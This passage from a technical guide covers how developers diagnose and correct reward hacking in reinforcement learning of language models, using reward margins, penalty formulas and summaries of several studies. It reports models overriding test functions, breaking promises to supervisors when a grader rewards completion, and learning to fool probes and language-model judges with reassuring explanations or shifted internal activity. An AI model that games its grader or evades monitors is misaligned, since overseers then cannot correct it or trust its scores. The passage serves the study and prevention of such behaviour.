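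The gpt-oss-20b models, by contrast, took harmful actions only slightly more often after learning to hack, and extreme misalignment stayed near zero. These models were much smaller, and the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters. The two studies also used different environments and tests, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters.

OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it forms an idea of what its grader will reward and acts on that idea. OpenAI notes that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about the grader without any special prompt. If special-casing is penalised, such a model might look for something else the grader will accept. The margin for special-casing would then be positive while another hack, which nobody had flagged, still earned full reward.

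## Deciding what failed and testing a corrected reward

A reward margin narrows down the possible reasons a behaviour survived training. The table applies when the developer has matched episodes by task and had people check a sample of the flags.

| Reward margin | Likely cause | Next measurement | Evidence against the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | The reward favours the behaviour | The margin for each reward component and difficulty level | Human readers' flags give a positive margin, or the behaviour spreads just as fast without the suspect component |
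| Near zero, narrow interval | Scoring is neutral | Separate margins for conditions where the habit helps and where it hurts | Large margins of opposite sign cancel out, or wrong flags have shrunk a real margin |
| Near zero, wide interval | Unknown, because there is too little data | The margin over more groups that contain both flagged and clean episodes | A narrower interval lies wholly on one side of zero, or wholly within the range that counts as neutral |
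| Positive but small against the group's spread | The penalty is too weak for the length of the run | The behaviour's margin next to the margin for passing, both in standard deviations | The behaviour rate falls no faster after the developers increase the penalty |
| Clearly positive, but the behaviour persists | Something other than the average reward | The behaviour rate on training tasks and in deployment, at several checkpoints | Fresh flags reveal a rewarded variant that the old flags missed |

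Neutral scoring explains why training did not remove a behaviour, but not why the behaviour became more common. If its rate rose during the run, the developer should look for other tasks where the reward favours it.

### A positive margin and a persistent behaviour

Suppose the margin for special-casing is +0.3 with a narrow interval, and users still find special-cased code. Comparing behaviour rates separates most of the explanations. These figures are made up:

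| Training tasks, start of run | Training tasks, end of run | Deployment | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 8% | The training tasks rarely elicit the behaviour |
| 20% | 17% | 18% | The updates are too weak |
| 20% | 1% | 15% | The change does not carry over, or the model acts on its beliefs about the grader |

When the training tasks rarely elicit the behaviour, the margin is estimated from only a few unusual episodes. The developer can confirm this by running the starting model on tasks taken from deployment. If the model often special-cases on those tasks, the developer should add them to the training set but measure their margin separately, because their grader may score the behaviour differently.

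Weak updates have several causes, including a low learning rate and flagged episodes that mostly fall in groups without contrast. The simplest test is to continue the run. If the share of flagged episodes keeps falling at about the predicted pace, the diagnosis holds. If it levels off, the remaining flagged episodes may show a variant of the behaviour that the reward doesn't penalise.

If an improvement in training doesn't carry over to deployment, the developer can start from a training task and make it more like deployment one change at a time, such as by changing the system prompt, the tools or the length of the conversation, until the behaviour returns. A later stage of training may also have restored the behaviour. For example, OpenAI found mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

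### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

A reward-seeking model can produce the same rates of special-casing as poor carry-over from training, because it stops special-casing where it expects a grader to penalise it and continues elsewhere. More training on the same tasks would not reveal the difference, since a model that has given up special-casing and one that is only avoiding a penalty both score well on them. To tell the two apart, the developer has to keep the task the same and change what the model believes about the grader.

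Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, developed a method for this:

1. Write documents, such as mock news articles and textbooks, which state as fact that the grader prefers one behaviour and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents.
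3. Fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

The accompanying blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), defines the result as

grader gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the opposite

A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Merely mentioning a behaviour in the documents can make it more common, but both copies read about both behaviours, so the subtraction removes much of this effect. The researchers fine-tuned the models instead of stating the preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt, or recognise a test and give the answer it thinks the evaluators want.

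Researchers applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
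|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The average gap across 14 coding evaluations of harmless style choices also tended to grow during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the model was not simply becoming more responsive to authority in general.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured gpt-oss-120b before and after Redwood Research trained it to hack rewards. Its average gap on a coding-style choice rose from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed far less for a Kimi K2.5 model with similar training, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

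In the honesty evaluation, both sets of documents pushed the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its original level, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The size of the trend also varied between evaluations, and all the checkpoints came from one model's training. Still, a 78-point gap is hard to attribute to side effects of the documents. When there is a gap like this, a low behaviour rate under grading does not show that the penalty fixed the behaviour, since the model may only have learned what this grader penalises.

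### Testing the cause by retraining

A reward margin is a correlation between flags and scores. Flagged episodes may also be shorter, more confident or more common at a particular stage of the run, and any of these differences could explain their scores. Even if the behaviour itself changes the score, how often the finished model shows the behaviour also depends on other tasks and stages of training.

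Soubki and colleagues describe how the biologist Malte Andersson handled a similar problem in 1982. Male long-tailed widowbirds with longer tails might attract more mates because females prefer long tails, or because healthier males grow longer tails. Andersson trimmed the tails of some males and glued the feathers onto others. The males with lengthened tails mated more successfully, even though the added feathers had not made them healthier.

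For a reward, the equivalent experiment changes the reward and nothing else:

1. Start every run from the same checkpoint.
2. Train one copy with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, using the same tasks in the same order and the same settings.
3. Repeat the pair with several random seeds.
4. Measure the behaviour rate on a fixed set of held-out tasks, with flags that played no part in either reward.
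5. Subtract the rates within each pair, and compare task performance in the same way.

In their arithmetic runs, Soubki and colleagues used the same underlying problems for every condition within each seed, so only the accuracy of the hints differed.

Suppose five pairs of runs end with special-casing rates of 14%, 18%, 11%, 20% and 16% under the original reward and 6%, 9%, 8%, 7% and 10% under the corrected one. The average difference is −7.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −12.4 to −3.2. This is good evidence that the correction reduces special-casing over a run of that length.

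An average can mislead when the outcomes fall into two clusters. In *Steering RL Training* (December 2025), which tested ways to stop a small model from cheating on programming problems, most runs ended with cheating either suppressed or at a rate of 40–60%. If a third of runs end at the high rate, a set of three runs will include none of them about 30% of the time, and a set of ten about 2% of the time. A report should therefore give the share of runs that ended at the high rate as well as the average rate.

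Starting from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour became common tests whether the original reward caused it to spread, while starting from a later one tests whether the corrected reward removes it. The results can differ because removing a bonus may stop the behaviour from spreading without discouraging it.

The runs can be short, but they must be long enough for the behaviour to change under the original reward. In *Steering RL Training*, the model took about 80 to 100 steps to discover the loophole. A 50-step comparison would have shown almost no hacking under either reward, and a developer might have concluded that the correction was unnecessary.

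### How large a penalty must be

If the reward favours a hack, the obvious correction is to subtract a penalty λ whenever a monitor flags an episode. The monitor will miss some hacks and flag some honest episodes, so the penalty must be larger than the reward gained by hacking. Let g be the average gain in task reward from hacking, q the share of hacks the monitor flags, and f the share of honest episodes it flags.

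1. Let C be the mean reward of honest episodes before the penalty. Hacks then average C + g.
2. The penalty lowers the honest mean to C − fλ.
3. It lowers the mean for hacks to C + g − qλ.
4. Subtracting gives

reward margin = (q − f)λ − g

The margin is positive only if

λ > g / (q − f)

Suppose hacking gains 0.5 in reward, and the monitor catches 60% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest episodes. The penalty must then exceed 0.5 / (0.6 − 0.1) = 1.0, so a penalty equal to the gain would be only half of what is needed. If the monitor caught 30% of hacks, the penalty would have to exceed 2.5. If it caught only 10%, no penalty would be enough, because it would flag hacks no more often than honest episodes.

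A penalty of 1.2 satisfies the condition in the first case. Setting an unflagged honest episode at zero, the rewards are:

| Episode | Share of its kind | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, not flagged | 90% | 0 |
| Honest, wrongly flagged | 10% | −1.2 |
| Hack, caught | 60% | −0.7 |
| Hack, missed | 40% | +0.5 |

Honest episodes average −0.12 and hacks average −0.22, so the margin is +0.10. But the hacks that the monitor misses still earn more than any honest episode in the table, because they receive no penalty and keep the whole gain of 0.5.

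A heavier penalty doesn't solve this. False alarms penalise honest episodes too, so raising the penalty lowers their average reward. With a penalty of λ, a missed hack earns 0.5 + 0.1λ more than the average honest episode, which is 0.62 more when λ is 1.2 and 1.0 more when λ is 5. Rewards that combine outcome and conduct have the same problem, because a hack that the judge misses still gets full marks.

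Whether this matters depends on why the monitor misses a hack. As in the earlier example of flagged episodes with two outcomes, training can select for missed hacks only if something in their text causes the monitor to miss them, such as a reassuring comment that it tends to accept. As these hacks become more common, q falls and the penalty needed rises.

### Penalties and screening

*Steering RL Training* compared penalties with screening, which removes flagged episodes from the update. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. The environment checked solutions by calling run_tests(), which the model could replace by defining its own version. A solution counted as a hack if it passed the model's version but failed the real tests.

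Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of episodes. After 200 steps without countermeasures, it hacked in about 79% of evaluation episodes. In another 14%, it solved the problem but also replaced the function.

The penalty equalled the reward for a correct solution. The researchers combined each countermeasure with four kinds of monitor: the true labels, the true labels with some flipped at random to give 90% or 70% accuracy, a probe of the model's internal activity, and a language-model judge (Claude Haiku 4.5). They compared coding performance against a model trained without the loophole.

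| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | About 0% hacking, coding better than the baseline | 0.9% hacking, coding better than the baseline |
| True labels, some flipped | Less hacking than with screening, but a larger loss in coding | More hacking, but a smaller loss in coding |
| Probe | 0% hacking | One run learned to hack |
| Language-model judge | Some protection, but weaker coding | Two of three runs learned to hack, and coding was weaker |

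Hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Screening prevents an update from encouraging a flagged hack, but does not discourage the hack. Even when screening used the true labels, the model increasingly replaced the test function while also solving the problem. The study did not count this as a hack, so screening left those episodes in training, where they continued to reinforce replacing the test function.

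On coding tasks, screening did about 2.3 percentage points better than penalties at the same monitor accuracy. A mistaken penalty discourages everything in an honest solution, whereas mistaken screening only discards the episode. Screening can still be dangerous if false alarms remove most of a batch, because the few hacks the monitor misses then dominate the update.

The judge's accuracy was only about 50% during training, but it caught roughly 85–95% of hacks, so it must have been flagging many honest episodes. This helps explain why its penalty gave some protection but also hurt coding performance.

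Some of these differences could be luck, because each setting had only three runs. With flipped labels at 90% accuracy, hacking under the penalty averaged 15%, and all or most of that probably came from the one run that learned to hack. None of the probe's runs learned to hack, even though the probe was only 80% accurate during training, but that is weak evidence that it was the better monitor.

### Monitors that models learn to evade

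Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) returned to the coding environment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, running ten seeds per setting for 400 steps. This time, most runs learned to hack under simple versions of both the probe penalty and the judge penalty.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the earlier probe was trained on hacks from the same environment and the later one on other kinds of data. When Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on hacks from the coding environment, it suppressed hacking again. In runs with new seeds, however, the model's internal activity shifted in ways that lowered the probe's scores, even though hacking stayed suppressed.

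Monitors with random errors did at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. This supports the argument about missed hacks, because random errors leave no pattern to exploit. Under the judge penalty, the share of hacks followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. The judge was slightly worse at recognising hacks with these features.

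Wong and colleagues also calculated what hacking was worth. Passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5. With a 90% accurate monitor and a penalty of 3, a hack earned 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, assuming that 35% of honest attempts succeeded. The formula for the penalty gives the same margin of +0.45, and it can also show how the answer changes with difficulty if all the code compiles:

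| Honest attempts that succeed | Gain from hacking | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 3.75 |
| 20% | 2.40 | 3.00 |
| 35% | 1.95 | 2.44 |
| 49% | 1.53 | 1.91 |

The untrained model solved about 20% of the problems in the standard training set, so by this estimate a penalty of 3 only offset the gain at the start of training. The same penalty was too small on problems the model never solved, so the gain, like the margin, needs a separate calculation for hard tasks.

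Easier problems reduced hacking, which is consistent with the table. Without a monitor, all runs on the standard set learned to hack, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set where the model initially solved 49% of the problems.

Wong and colleagues tried penalties of half, one and two times the reward for a correct solution. Small penalties did not stop hacking, and neither did monitors that rarely flagged anything. But when the largest penalty was also proportional to the monitor's score, the model ended up giving only wrong answers that scored well with the monitor in 40% of runs. So the formula gives a minimum penalty, and a developer who goes far above it should watch task performance closely.

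Better-designed penalties worked in a medical chat environment that gave half as much reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis as for giving the correct one. The researchers used a stronger judge, made it flag more readily and replaced some hard questions with easier ones. Sycophancy was 23.2 points lower than after training without a monitor, matching the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, and accuracy did not fall.

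### Penalties that change during training

A fixed penalty covers only the behaviours that developers already know about. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had a language model look for new ones while training continued. Their method, Dynalize, repeats this cycle every five steps:

1. Sample 32 episodes from the previous batch, two from each of 16 groups.
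2. Give them to a language model with their reward-model scores, marking which had a positive advantage.
3. Ask it to describe flaws that high-scoring episodes share, in terms that a judge can check in a single response.
4. Keep a proposal only if it has evidence from at least two groups and does not repeat an existing penalty. Add at most one.
5. Drop any penalty that none of the sampled episodes trigger.

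A smaller language model checks every training episode against the current list, and each behaviour it finds costs 0.5 points.

The researchers tested this on clinical counselling and creative writing, and reported one run per reward in each. With the reward model alone, its scores kept rising while results on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell. Towards the end of training, the counselling model averaged 3.84 out of 6 with Dynalize and 3.39 without it. The creative writing scores were 60.8 out of 100 with Dynalize and 56.0 without it. The language model that proposed penalties also judged the benchmarks, but two other judges gave the same result for counselling.

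Dynalize found 20 behaviours in counselling. The rarer ones, such as heavy use of dashes and repeated reassurance that an exercise would be no burden, disappeared within a few steps of being penalised. The most common ones became much rarer but persisted at low rates until the end of training. These included asking several questions at once, opening with conversational filler, and telling patients what they had realised before they said so themselves.

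The paper does not establish why these behaviours persisted. The reward model may have favoured them by more than 0.5 points in some contexts, the judge may have missed some cases, or the decline may have slowed as the behaviours became rare. Computing the margin on the remaining episodes, with the penalty included, would help distinguish these explanations.

A general penalty did not always cover a specific habit. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose to about 60% under the reward model alone, and it rose in the same way with Dynalize until a penalty explicitly covered such openings. Penalties for unrequested psychological explanations entered the list at steps 25, 102 and 177, each with a slightly different definition. The model may have been changing how it gave these explanations, or the duplicate filter may have let similar penalties through.

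The researchers also tried to repair the reward model itself by adding about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000 and retraining it. The new comparisons favoured high-scoring replies without the penalised behaviours. The reward model's accuracy on test data barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A new model trained against the retrained reward model still learned to exploit it, mostly through different behaviours. A developer who checked only the original list of behaviours after this repair could have found every margin improved and missed the new problems.

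### Repeating the check with fresh flags

After any change to the reward, the developers need new episodes and new flags, because the old flags may no longer describe what the model does. Suppose 20% of episodes are hacks and a monitor catches 80% of them, so it flags 16% of episodes. After the developers add a penalty, the model disguises its hacks and the monitor catches only 10% of them. If 20% of episodes are still hacks, the monitor now flags 2% of episodes. This drop makes the penalty appear to have removed seven eighths of the hacks, although the model hacks as often as before.

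Real monitors can deteriorate almost this much. Wong and colleagues tested a probe for invented facts in short biographies. It caught 68% of the invented facts in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model learned to exploit the reward.

Changing to another automatic monitor may not be enough. In three coding runs, the tricks that fooled the judge used in training also fooled three judges not used in training. The training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the other judges' accuracy fell by between 30% and 34% on the same episodes.

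People should therefore also read flagged, unflagged and high-scoring episodes from the end of the corrected run. If they find a new form of the behaviour, the developer should add it to the definition, flag the episodes again and recompute the margin under the corrected reward. The developer should also apply the new definition to earlier episodes so that the behaviour rates are comparable.

Behaviours that have disappeared should stay on the list. In the creative-writing run, Dynalize added a penalty for excessive length at step 25, later dropped it, and had to add it again at step 45.
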